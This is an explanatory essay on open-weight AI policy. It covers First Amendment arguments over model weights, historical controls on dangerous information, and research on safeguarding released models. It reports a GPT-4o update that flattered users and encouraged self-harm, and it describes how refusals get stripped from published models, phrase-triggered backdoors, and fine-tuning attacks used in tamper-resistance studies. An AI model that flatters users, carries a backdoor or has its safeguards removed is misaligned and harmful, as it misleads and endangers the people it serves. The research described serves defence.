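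In *Code is Speech*, the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman (2009) describes the "legal tinkering" and protests of free-software developers during these years, with the Debian project and both arrests among her main examples. Debian's developers already debated which licences were acceptable, so legal argument was familiar to them. The Society Pages, reviewing her later book, credits her with showing how the idea that code is speech let developers draw on classical liberal ideals. On this view, the freedoms to study a program and pass on a changed version resemble the freedoms to read and to publish. But according to an interview in Communications of the ACM, some hackers want open access without thinking of it as free speech, and others are keen to assert intellectual property.

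The belief that "code is speech" became broader than the law behind it. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another federal appeals court accepted that the First Amendment applied to DeCSS but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the belief rests on a misreading of the Bernstein opinion. He takes the opinion to mean only that being code doesn't stop something from being speech. He also notes that other courts widely cited the opinion even though it had no legal force.

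Recent rulings fit his reading. In Green v. Department of Justice (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, which it saw as regulating an act rather than a message. In CDK Global v. Brnovich (2021), the Ninth Circuit declined to block an Arizona law that required software companies to give outside firms access to car dealers' data, even though complying meant writing code.

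### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein's case against First Amendment protection for weights starts with how people use them. Programmers read source code to learn what it does, but even a skilled engineer can't do that with weights, whose main use is to make a machine produce answers. In this respect weights resemble object code, whose protection the Bernstein panel left undecided. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

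Those who favour protection make several arguments. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to count as "pure speech" themselves because they are made from human expression and are models of it, though it concedes that the point is contestable. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* relies instead on Americans' constitutional right to receive information, including what a model produces. A third argument treats weights as scientific data, which researchers publish so that others can study them.

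One problem with the "pure speech" argument is that it is hard to say who is speaking. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle. Its user and everyone at OpenAI might reject that opinion, in which case no person has communicated anything. The audience argument is stronger, but it protects access to answers more than access to weights, and most people already get answers from closed models. Salib, a legal scholar who denies that a model's outputs are protected speech, still thinks that rules on tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers, need some First Amendment review.

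Rozenshtein answers the argument from scientific study with an objection that the law professor Orin Kerr raised against the Junger ruling. Handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because every object conveys information about itself. Kerr's point is a good reason not to protect weights merely because researchers can learn from them. It is a weaker objection to protecting source code, which programmers also write for each other to read.

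The functional view is therefore more convincing for an ordinary safety rule, but it wouldn't protect every law on weights. If Congress banned only models that criticised the government, a court would hardly need to decide what weights are before striking the law down. Rozenshtein also allows that the First Amendment would apply if someone published weights mainly as a protest against AI regulation.

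Courts demand more of the government the closer a restriction comes to speech:

| How a court sees the restriction | Level of scrutiny | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| A rule on conduct that expresses nothing | Rational basis | A reasonable connection to a legitimate aim |
| A rule on what partly expressive material does | Intermediate scrutiny | An important interest, a real harm, and no more restriction of speech than necessary |
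| A rule on the content of speech | Strict scrutiny | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |

The judges in Junger's case had in mind intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the harms it cites are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rule would reduce them directly. If a court applied this test to model weights, the outcome would depend largely on marginal risk, the harm that open release adds beyond what people could already cause.

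### Licensing with safeguards

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that governments don't have to wait for an answer. He proposes building First Amendment protections into any scheme for licensing weights. The faults that Fletcher found in the encryption rules suggest that these protections would need to include at least specific grounds for refusal, a firm deadline and prompt review by a judge.

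*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* suggests borrowing from existing regimes, such as those for certifying new aircraft and approving medicines in stages. Officials in those fields publish criteria that applicants can try to meet. Without such criteria, a licensing order is open to the objection Bernstein raised. In June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to access two closed Anthropic models. A statement carried in *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), from the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the control "a prior restraint or a licensing system" and complained that officials had disclosed neither the threat nor their legal authority.

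Vagle's approach has the advantage that a court could uphold the government's rules even if it decided that weights are speech. The main difficulty is deadlines, because First Amendment law treats delay as a form of censorship, so officials can't hold an application indefinitely while they test a model. If they run out of time and the developer publishes a dangerous model, they can't recall it. Opponents of licensing may also doubt that good procedure is enough. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to a US agency that was studying open weights, argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict both the publication and the use of open models.

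### Why AI models differ from encryption

Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Fletcher pointed out that people were sending card numbers and private messages over networks that others could easily monitor, and she thought controls on encryption might affect everyone's right to privacy. Encryption can hide a crime from the police, but it doesn't teach anyone how to commit one. A capable AI model can also protect its user, for example by finding flaws in the user's software, but it may supply the skill needed to attack someone else.

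The encryption controls also made the people they were supposed to protect less secure. Because the rules were stricter for longer keys, which are harder to guess, American companies deliberately used short keys in products for export. Some of that weak encryption stayed in use long after the rules changed. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on it and then read the traffic. Limits on open-weight models could also harm defenders if they depend on those models, but the limits wouldn't build a flaw into everyone else's software.

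The two technologies also differ in how many people can produce them. One student wrote Snuffle, and mathematicians abroad could write something similar, so an American licence could do little to keep encryption from foreign governments. Few organisations can train a model as large as Mistral Large 4, so governments have only a handful of developers to deal with before a release.

Once released, model weights are as hard to recall as PGP was. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Muffett answered Rozenshtein's essay by predicting that people would print weights on T-shirts by 2026. That might work for a very small model, but Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights, which would fill about a billion pages at a thousand numbers a page.

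## When has openness given way to control?

The US government freed most published encryption software from export controls in 2000. In other fields, officials and researchers have sometimes had more success in holding back dangerous information. They have tried to withhold an article on the hydrogen bomb, two papers on bird flu, files for 3D-printing guns, and the software flaws that security researchers find. How each case ended depended only partly on how dangerous the information was.

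### The hydrogen-bomb article

In February 1979, the editors of The Progressive, a left-wing American monthly, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The writer, a freelancer named Howard Morland, had never held a security clearance and had pieced the account together from published sources, visits to weapons plants and interviews. He and his editors thought that secrecy gave Americans a false sense of security and kept them out of decisions about nuclear weapons.

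Officials told the magazine that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act treats almost all information about nuclear weapon design as "restricted data", whoever produces it. It forbids anyone to disclose such data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage.

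In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the Wisconsin district court barred a magazine from publishing the technical passages of an article on the hydrogen bomb, first for a few days and then, on 26 March, until trial. He conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide: "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." A country would still need advanced industry and a team of capable scientists. But he thought the article could spare a medium-sized country some dead ends, and noted that only five countries had the bomb a quarter of a century after the first American test. The magazine argued that everything in the article was already public. Warren found that some of the central ideas were not, and added that it takes skill to pick out and combine the relevant public facts.

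Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the mistake later, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. This argument has no obvious limit. A judge who weighs a possible catastrophe against a temporary loss of free speech will always rule against publication unless he also considers the likelihood of the catastrophe, which Warren never estimated. In 1971, two Supreme Court justices had required direct, immediate and irreparable harm before a court could block publication. Warren thought the article met that test, although it could have done harm only through a foreign weapons programme that would have taken years.

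The order lasted six months. In that time, a researcher found two reports with details of bomb designs on the library shelves at Los Alamos, a government weapons laboratory. Officials said someone had declassified them by mistake. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that officials had effectively confirmed Morland's account in their statements to the court. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own design from public sources.

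The government gave up, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). The magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether Warren was right. According to Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, his opinion still serves as a precedent in disputes over classified information.

### The bird flu papers

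In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his team in Rotterdam had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but they had probably caught it directly from birds. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team at the University of Wisconsin had similar results, submitted his to Nature.

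US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on research that could be misused, to review both papers. In December, the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the information others would need to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal authority over the journals.

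The board's plan would still have given the full text to scientists with a proven need, but someone had to decide who qualified. One of the laboratories was Dutch and one of the journals was international, and *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* reports that no authority was both able and willing to decide.

The board reviewed revised versions in March 2012 and changed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka thought members had come to understand the work's value for public health. The World Health Organization had already advised full publication. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

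*Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* sets out Fouchier's case for publishing. He argued that countries with outbreaks could watch for the dangerous mutations and act quickly if they found them, and that terrorists had much easier options than modifying bird flu. The first argument is stronger because it identifies people who would use the details to protect others. The second depends on how difficult the work was in 2012, and techniques that only experts can manage tend to become easier.

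Dutch officials also wanted a say, and they saw an export licence as their only legal instrument, according to *Gain-of-Function Debate* (van der Bruggen, 2015). European Union export rules cover applied research on dangerous pathogens but exempt basic research. Fouchier insisted that his work was basic but applied for a licence under protest. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without one, according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (Arms Control Law, 2015). He received the licence on 27 April 2012.

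His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then challenged the licence requirement in court. In 2013, a district court ruled for the government. It held that making H5N1 airborne was "a practical goal" and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, as CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports. An appeals court annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015 because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to sue about. It did not decide whether the state may require a licence to publish such research. The Dutch government continued to tell parliament that researchers must check whether they need one, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, its official publications service.

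The Dutch position is almost the opposite of the American publication exclusion, because the Dutch government treated publishing in a foreign journal as itself an export.

Controls on flu research soon moved to an earlier stage. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to a 60-day pause in experiments of this kind, which they extended to about a year. From 2013, the US health department funded such work only if it met seven conditions, one of which was that the researchers expected to share their results widely. The government could then decide before the dangerous knowledge existed, and avoid having to censor a finished paper. Epstein notes that the American policies, up to and including the one issued in 2024, leave a large gap because they apply only to research that the government funds.

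### Files for printing guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a group led by the Texas law student Cody Wilson, posted plans for a 3D-printable pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, under the same arms export rules that had once covered encryption. The group complied, but copies were already on file-sharing sites and are still easy to find.

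Defense Distributed sued in 2015, partly on free speech grounds. The State Department settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish its gun files, but several states persuaded a federal court to block the change. Meanwhile, the government was moving control of most civilian firearms exports to the Commerce Department. That department's rules exclude published material, so they would not have covered any gun file that someone had posted online.

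The Commerce Department closed that route in January 2020 with an exception that BIS, its export control bureau, justified on national security and foreign policy grounds. Under this exception, posted software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, remains controlled if it is ready to feed into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The exception took effect for these files on 26 May 2021, after a court stopped blocking it. It covers files posted before that date and any file type that a program can turn into working machine instructions, according to International Trade Insights' *After 9th Circuit Mandate BIS Formally Assumes Jurisdiction Over 3D Printed Firearms* (2021). BIS repealed a later set of restrictions on gun exports in 2025, but the exception for posted files remains in eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

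For AI, the wording of this exception may matter more than its effect on guns. Officials defined the files they wanted to control by their function, and they applied the rule to material that was already public. They could define model weights similarly, since weights are also files that a machine can use directly.

In practice, the export rule has not made gun files scarce, though it may deter some law-abiding people from posting them. It restricts posting a file where foreigners can download it, but not handing the same file to another American. Designers have kept producing new guns, and by 2020 a group called Deterrence Dispensed claimed thousands of members.

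### Flaws in software

Security researchers customarily delay publishing the vulnerabilities they find, which are mistakes in a program that an attacker could exploit. They usually tell the supplier before anyone else, and publish the flaw after the supplier has written a correction, called a patch, and sent it to users. This practice, known as responsible or coordinated disclosure, developed without a law requiring it.

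The delay before publication is short. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe mention delays of around a month. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives suppliers 90 days to fix them. Researchers usually publish after the deadline even if the supplier has done nothing. Without the threat of publication, a supplier could save money by ignoring flaws its customers hadn't heard of.

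The custom of publishing security flaws depends on patches being quick and cheap. In 2003, the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices, hotels and apartment buildings. The only complete remedy he knew of was to replace the systems, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he was following the custom in computer security, where publishing a flaw usually gets it fixed.

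### How publication helps attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe use the dispute over locks to illustrate their more general claim that publishing dangerous research helps both the people who want to misuse it and those trying to stop them, and that the balance varies by field.

Publication gives little help to attackers who would have discovered the information themselves or learned it from each other, or who lack the skill, money or equipment to use it. The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply a discovery but not make it. The form of publication also matters, because a working tool helps people who could not have followed a scientific paper. Shevlane and Dafoe expected published model weights to be especially useful to people who could not afford to train a model.

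Defenders gain from publication if they learn something they didn't know and can act on it. Whether they can act depends on how many people will look for a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how much it costs to deliver it to everyone at risk. For software flaws, these factors usually favour defenders. Nuclear weapons are the opposite, because a drawing of a uranium centrifuge helps a country towards a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours defend against one. Pathogen research falls between the two. Scientists can develop treatments for some diseases fairly quickly, but they still have no vaccine for HIV.

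Researchers often say that holding back is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe tell them to ignore this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a field that can act together, as the flu researchers did in 2012, but less helpful to a single government, which cannot assume that foreign laboratories will follow its rules.

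In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full weights for several months, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed one to study. Two students at Brown University published their own version to show that withholding the weights was futile. Any current open-weight model writes far better than GPT-2, so the dispute over its release is over.

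Shevlane and Dafoe replied that AI misuse often exploits people rather than software. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no supplier can patch. Software that detects fakes is only a partial answer, since attackers can test their fakes against it and use the ones it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not count the wider benefits of openness, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a general case for secrecy.

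### Comparing the cases

Most of the factors that Shevlane and Dafoe identify appear in this comparison of the four cases with encryption.

| | Hydrogen-bomb article | H5N1 papers | Gun files | Software flaws | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst misuse | Nuclear war | A pandemic | Shootings | Theft or failure of vital services | Hiding crimes and espionage |
| Defence | None that is adequate | Slow and expensive | Slow (policing and security checks) | Usually fast and cheap | Other methods of investigation |
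| What attackers still need | Advanced industry and expert teams | Expert skill and a laboratory | A machine and ammunition | Sometimes almost nothing | A computer |
| Already available? | Partly | Partly | Ordinary guns, yes | Others can often find the flaw | Yes, including abroad |
| Can anyone undo the release? | No | No | No | No, but a patch removes most of the danger | No |
| Outcome | Court order, dropped after six months | Full publication of revised papers | Licence required, but copies circulate | Publication after a short delay | Controls mostly lifted |

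The best explanation for why controls failed is that the information was already available elsewhere. The government dropped its case against The Progressive when other people published similar information, and American rules on encryption could not stop foreigners from writing their own. Researchers delay publishing software flaws because developers may be able to fix them in the meantime. A month's delay is worthwhile if a patch is ready by then, but it achieves little if no patch is coming.

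The severity of the possible harm does not reliably predict which information was restricted. A flu pandemic could kill millions, yet the journals printed both papers in full. A printed pistol endangers far fewer people but has its own export rule. The obstacles to using the information explain part of this difference, because a gun file is close to a finished product, while a flu paper is useful only to someone with a laboratory and years of training. But the same reasoning would have favoured publishing Morland's article, since building a hydrogen bomb takes more resources than anything else in the table.

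In all five cases, nobody could take the information back once it was published, so that can't explain why the cases ended differently. But it does explain why officials tried to act before publication instead of punishing people afterwards.

Legal authority also mattered a great deal, though it is not in the table. Warren could point to a statute written for nuclear secrets, and the State Department already had power over arms exports. The American biosecurity board had no power over journals, and Dutch officials had to stretch a law meant for trade. Governments seem to have controlled what their existing laws happened to cover more than what was most dangerous. Five cases can't establish a general rule, especially since most are well known because someone went to court or protested.

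### A model that can attack computers and one that can help make a pathogen

The same properties lead to different advice for dangerous AI models that are very good at finding and exploiting software flaws than for those that are very good at helping people work on dangerous pathogens.

| | Strong cyber ability | Strong biological ability |
|---|---|---|
| Worst misuse | Attacks on many organisations at once, including hospitals | A pandemic |
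| Defence | Weeks for well-maintained software, years for old equipment | Often months or years, and sometimes no effective remedy |
| What attackers still need | Computing power and a way to reach the target | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill |
| Already available? | Depends on existing models and tools | Depends on existing models, books and papers |
| Can anyone undo the release? | No, but patches reduce the danger | No |

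Much of the cyber model's ability is useful to defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can run it on their own programs and repair the flaws it finds. That is a good argument for eventual release. But unlike publishing a single flaw, publishing the model might reveal thousands at once, and the volunteers who maintain many open-source programs could not fix them all in a month. Some hospitals and factories also depend on old equipment that nobody updates.

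A developer could adapt coordinated disclosure by giving suppliers and maintainers early access to the model, then publishing the weights after these groups have had time to fix the most serious flaws. The delay should depend on how quickly patches reach users, which is measurable. Setting the release date in advance would put pressure on suppliers, as Project Zero's deadline does. If another open-weight model already had the same ability, waiting would protect very few people and deprive defenders of a useful tool.

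A short delay would help much less with the biological model. Vaccine researchers could use it too, but an outbreak could spread before they developed, tested and manufactured a vaccine. The case for withholding the weights, or removing the dangerous ability before release, is therefore stronger and might hold for years.

The case for withholding a model depends mainly on how much it helps its user overcome the remaining obstacles. Fouchier could argue that his paper was of little use to terrorists because the work was so difficult. A model may reduce the skill needed because, unlike a paper, it can answer questions and help its user correct mistakes. It can also select and combine public facts, which Warren thought took considerable expertise. But it doesn't supply materials or a laboratory. If tests showed that it added little to what people could learn from books and existing models, the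 case for withholding it would be weak, however terrible a pandemic would be.

The biosecurity board could not find anyone to decide which scientists should see the full flu papers. A company that runs a closed model can make this kind of decision itself, by letting verified vaccine researchers ask questions that it refuses to answer for others. That preserves some of the scientific benefit without releasing the weights. It also lets a private company choose who may do the research, which is the kind of control over users that Stallman objects to.

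In practice, one general model may have both abilities, and a developer can't publish the weights for only one of them. If the developer could remove the biological ability so that fine-tuning couldn't restore it, the model could be released once software suppliers had time to prepare. Otherwise, the developer would have to decide whether and when to publish based on the biological risk, and network defenders would have to use the model as a closed service in the meantime.

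## Does openness make an AI model safer?

Open-source programmers have long argued that publishing code makes it more secure, because more people can look for mistakes in it. Mark Zuckerberg made the same argument for Meta's Llama models in 2024. He claimed that open models may be safer than closed ones, which, as Nobel and colleagues point out, goes further than saying their benefits outweigh their risks. In July 2026, many technology companies signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which takes a similar position. The history of open-source software partly supports the argument, but the argument depends on reviewers being able to read what they review, and they can hardly read a model's weights.

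### Heartbleed and the XZ backdoor

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the argument its best-known form in the late 1990s: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If thousands of people use a program and can read its source code, someone will probably notice each mistake and someone else will know how to fix it. Nobel and colleagues see some of the same advantage in AI. Researchers anywhere can test an open-weight model for prejudice or dangerous answers and publish what they find, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may test it and how thoroughly.

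Serious flaws in software can take years to come to light even when anyone can read the code. This happened with OpenSSL, a free encryption library on which much of the web relied. One of its programmers left out a check on the length of a message, and attackers could exploit the omission to read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. The faulty version came out in March 2012, but the flaw, later called Heartbleed, became public only in April 2014, after a Google researcher and a Finnish security company had found it independently. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time, and very few of the thousands of companies that depended on the code had paid anyone to check it.

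Someone using the name Jia Tan deliberately planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most versions of Linux, after contributing to it for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers. The backdoor would have let whoever held the right key take control of affected servers. In March 2024, Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to XZ. He warned other developers about five weeks after the first infected release, when the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

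In both cases the public could have found the flaw earlier, but nobody was looking in the right place. Openness helped more once someone suspected a problem, because Freund could trace the delay to its source and others could confirm his finding within hours. The attacker evidently expected some review and put the backdoor where reviewers seldom look, in compressed test data and in a script missing from the public code repository. A model's weights consist entirely of data that reviewers can't read.

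### When the flaw is in the weights

People who have the weights can question a model as often as they like without the developer's permission, measure what happens inside it, and test altered versions. They usually can't see the training data, so they may find a fault without finding its cause. A malicious developer could also train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that open-weight models are more prone to such backdoors because they often pass between many people, any of whom could add one. A user might notice odd behaviour, as Freund did, but couldn't trace it to a line of code.

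Outsiders can also do less to repair an open-weight model than to repair open-source software. Intel and AMD regularly send Linux's maintainers improvements for their own chips, and the maintainers merge them into the version everyone receives. Nobel and colleagues argue that this can't happen with weights alone, because nobody can confidently predict how a change will affect the rest of the model. An outsider can fine-tune a model to correct a fault and publish the result, but has to repeat the work when the developer issues a new version. If the fault comes from the training data or the design, users may have to ask the developer to fix it, as they would with a closed product.

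Even a good repair may not reach existing copies. Ordinary software has this problem too, and some servers remained vulnerable to Heartbleed for years, but many programs update themselves. Casper and colleagues contrast two of OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

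### Safety research that needs weights

Openness most clearly benefits safety researchers outside the large companies. It lets them run experiments that are impossible through a chat service, such as examining a model's internal calculations or checking whether more training restores an ability that its developer suppressed. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study a model close to the best of its time. *TamperBench* (2026) compares how well 21 open-weight models resist nine kinds of tampering. Researchers have also used commercial fine-tuning services to expose weaknesses in closed models. Companies can offer some of this access without releasing their models, but they can also refuse or withdraw it.

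Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards. He has a point, because some of this research concerns dangers that exist only when the public has the weights. Much of it also uses small models. The benefit to research is therefore a good reason to publish many models. It is a weaker reason to publish a model with a dangerous new ability if researchers could study the same problem on a less capable one. They can't always do so, because results from small models may not hold for large ones.

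### Which safeguards survive release

Developers of closed models use several safeguards at once, so that one may catch what another misses. Publishing a model's weights affects each safeguard differently.

| Safeguard | How it works | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | A separate program blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can switch it off |
| Identity checks | Only approved people get certain answers | Works only at hosts that choose to do it |
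| Monitoring and bans | The developer looks for misuse and closes accounts | Works only at hosts that choose to do it |
| Correction or withdrawal | The developer replaces a faulty model | Old copies keep working |
| Trained refusals | The model learns to decline dangerous requests | Present in every copy, but removable |
| Unlearning | Further training suppresses knowledge the model already has | Present in every copy, but usually easy to reverse |
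| Filtered training data | The model never learns the dangerous material | Lasts longer, but users can supply the material themselves |

A developer can publish a filter together with the weights. This helps a company building a safe product, but people who intend harm will leave the filter out. Trained refusals are almost as easy to remove. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a common search term for models with their refusals removed. Refusals may still stop casual users, as one participant in the deepfake project expected a pornography filter to do. They offer little protection against a determined person, who can often download a version that someone else has already altered.

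Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers who publish weights can therefore only make misuse slower and more expensive, and several research groups have tried to measure by how much.

### Filtering the training data

The best-tested method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because an ability the model never learned is harder to bring out than one that later training hides. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with and without text about dangerous biology.

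Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". About nine in ten documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. A small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then judged the rest. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document the first had flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data. The two-stage filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

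O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on these questions and about the same in other subjects. To see whether an attacker could add the missing knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models were still substantially resistant, whereas safeguards added after training have typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival method that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it did not undo the filtering.

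The protection is less impressive in absolute terms. The attack took 17 hours on two processors, and continuing it would have cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get than computing power, because the collection they used, including its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. But they don't know how much material a real attacker would need.

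Filtered models can also use information they are given. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. People who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so this weakness matters most if the model helps them understand or apply it.

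Filtering seems to work for specialised scientific knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for general behaviour such as insulting people. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether developers could filter out the ability to attack computers without losing the ability to defend them. Biology is therefore a relatively good case for filtering, and it is also where a short delay before release helps least. However, O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge in fairly weak models, not whether a leading model could guide someone through laboratory work.

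### Training a model to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make the finished model resist harmful fine-tuning, for example by simulating attacks during training. They often report that their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other teams run the attacks, and stronger protection tends to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *TamperBench* describes "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because each study chooses its own attacks and measures.

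*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) suggests that such training works better if it starts earlier. Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical text out of the training data and periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. With a model of one billion parameters, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they did after filtering alone. The method somewhat reduces performance on other text, though the trade-off improved as the models grew. However, the model was tiny by current standards, medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and previous defences looked strong until outsiders attacked them.

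### Modules that a developer can remove

If a developer filters virology out of a model's training data, vaccine researchers also get a model without that knowledge. Giving it to them while withholding it from other users would normally require training two models, which is very expensive at the scale of the best ones. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) for getting both versions from a single training run.

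A GRAM model has a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology. Ordinary text trains the core. Virology text always trains the virology module, but it trains the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer could delete that module from the version it publishes and keep it in a closed service for approved laboratories.

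Roland and colleagues tested this on a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Removing a module weakened the model in that subject about as much as filtering would have, and hardly affected the core. GRAM needed one training run instead of the five that filtering required. Its results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

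GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half the training data by subject, as might happen with a careless filter. After removal, the GRAM model performed as well on the sensitive subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, while the filtered model performed as well as one 85% of the way through. The GRAM model still kept considerable ability in those subjects, though some of it is probably general language ability that helps with any text.

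The tests of whether an attacker could restore the deleted subjects were much easier to pass than those in *Deep Ignorance*. They used about half a million tokens, about 600 times fewer, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data would restore part of the ability. The tests also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out dangerous tasks. The researchers don't know how the method interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and says it has not used GRAM in any product and may never do so. The method could one day let a developer publish a model without its biological abilities, but nobody has shown that it is strong enough to do this.

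*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding part of a model defeats the purpose of an open release. It proposes publishing everything in one file and giving approved users a key to the restricted abilities. The developer would need to be very confident in the lock, since attackers could work on their own copies indefinitely.

### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

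Others can change a published model, so testing only the version the developer releases may miss the main danger. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as a well-funded attacker could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed that this attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. They produced a version that refused almost nothing but kept its general abilities, and gave it further training in biology and cyberattacks.

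The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. A model at the High level could give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model. In cybersecurity it scored below o3, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI decided that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what people could already do with open-weight models.

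Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. That makes the method a useful precedent, but the findings are limited because OpenAI was assessing its own product and most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks. OpenAI also didn't give the rival open models the same extra training, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

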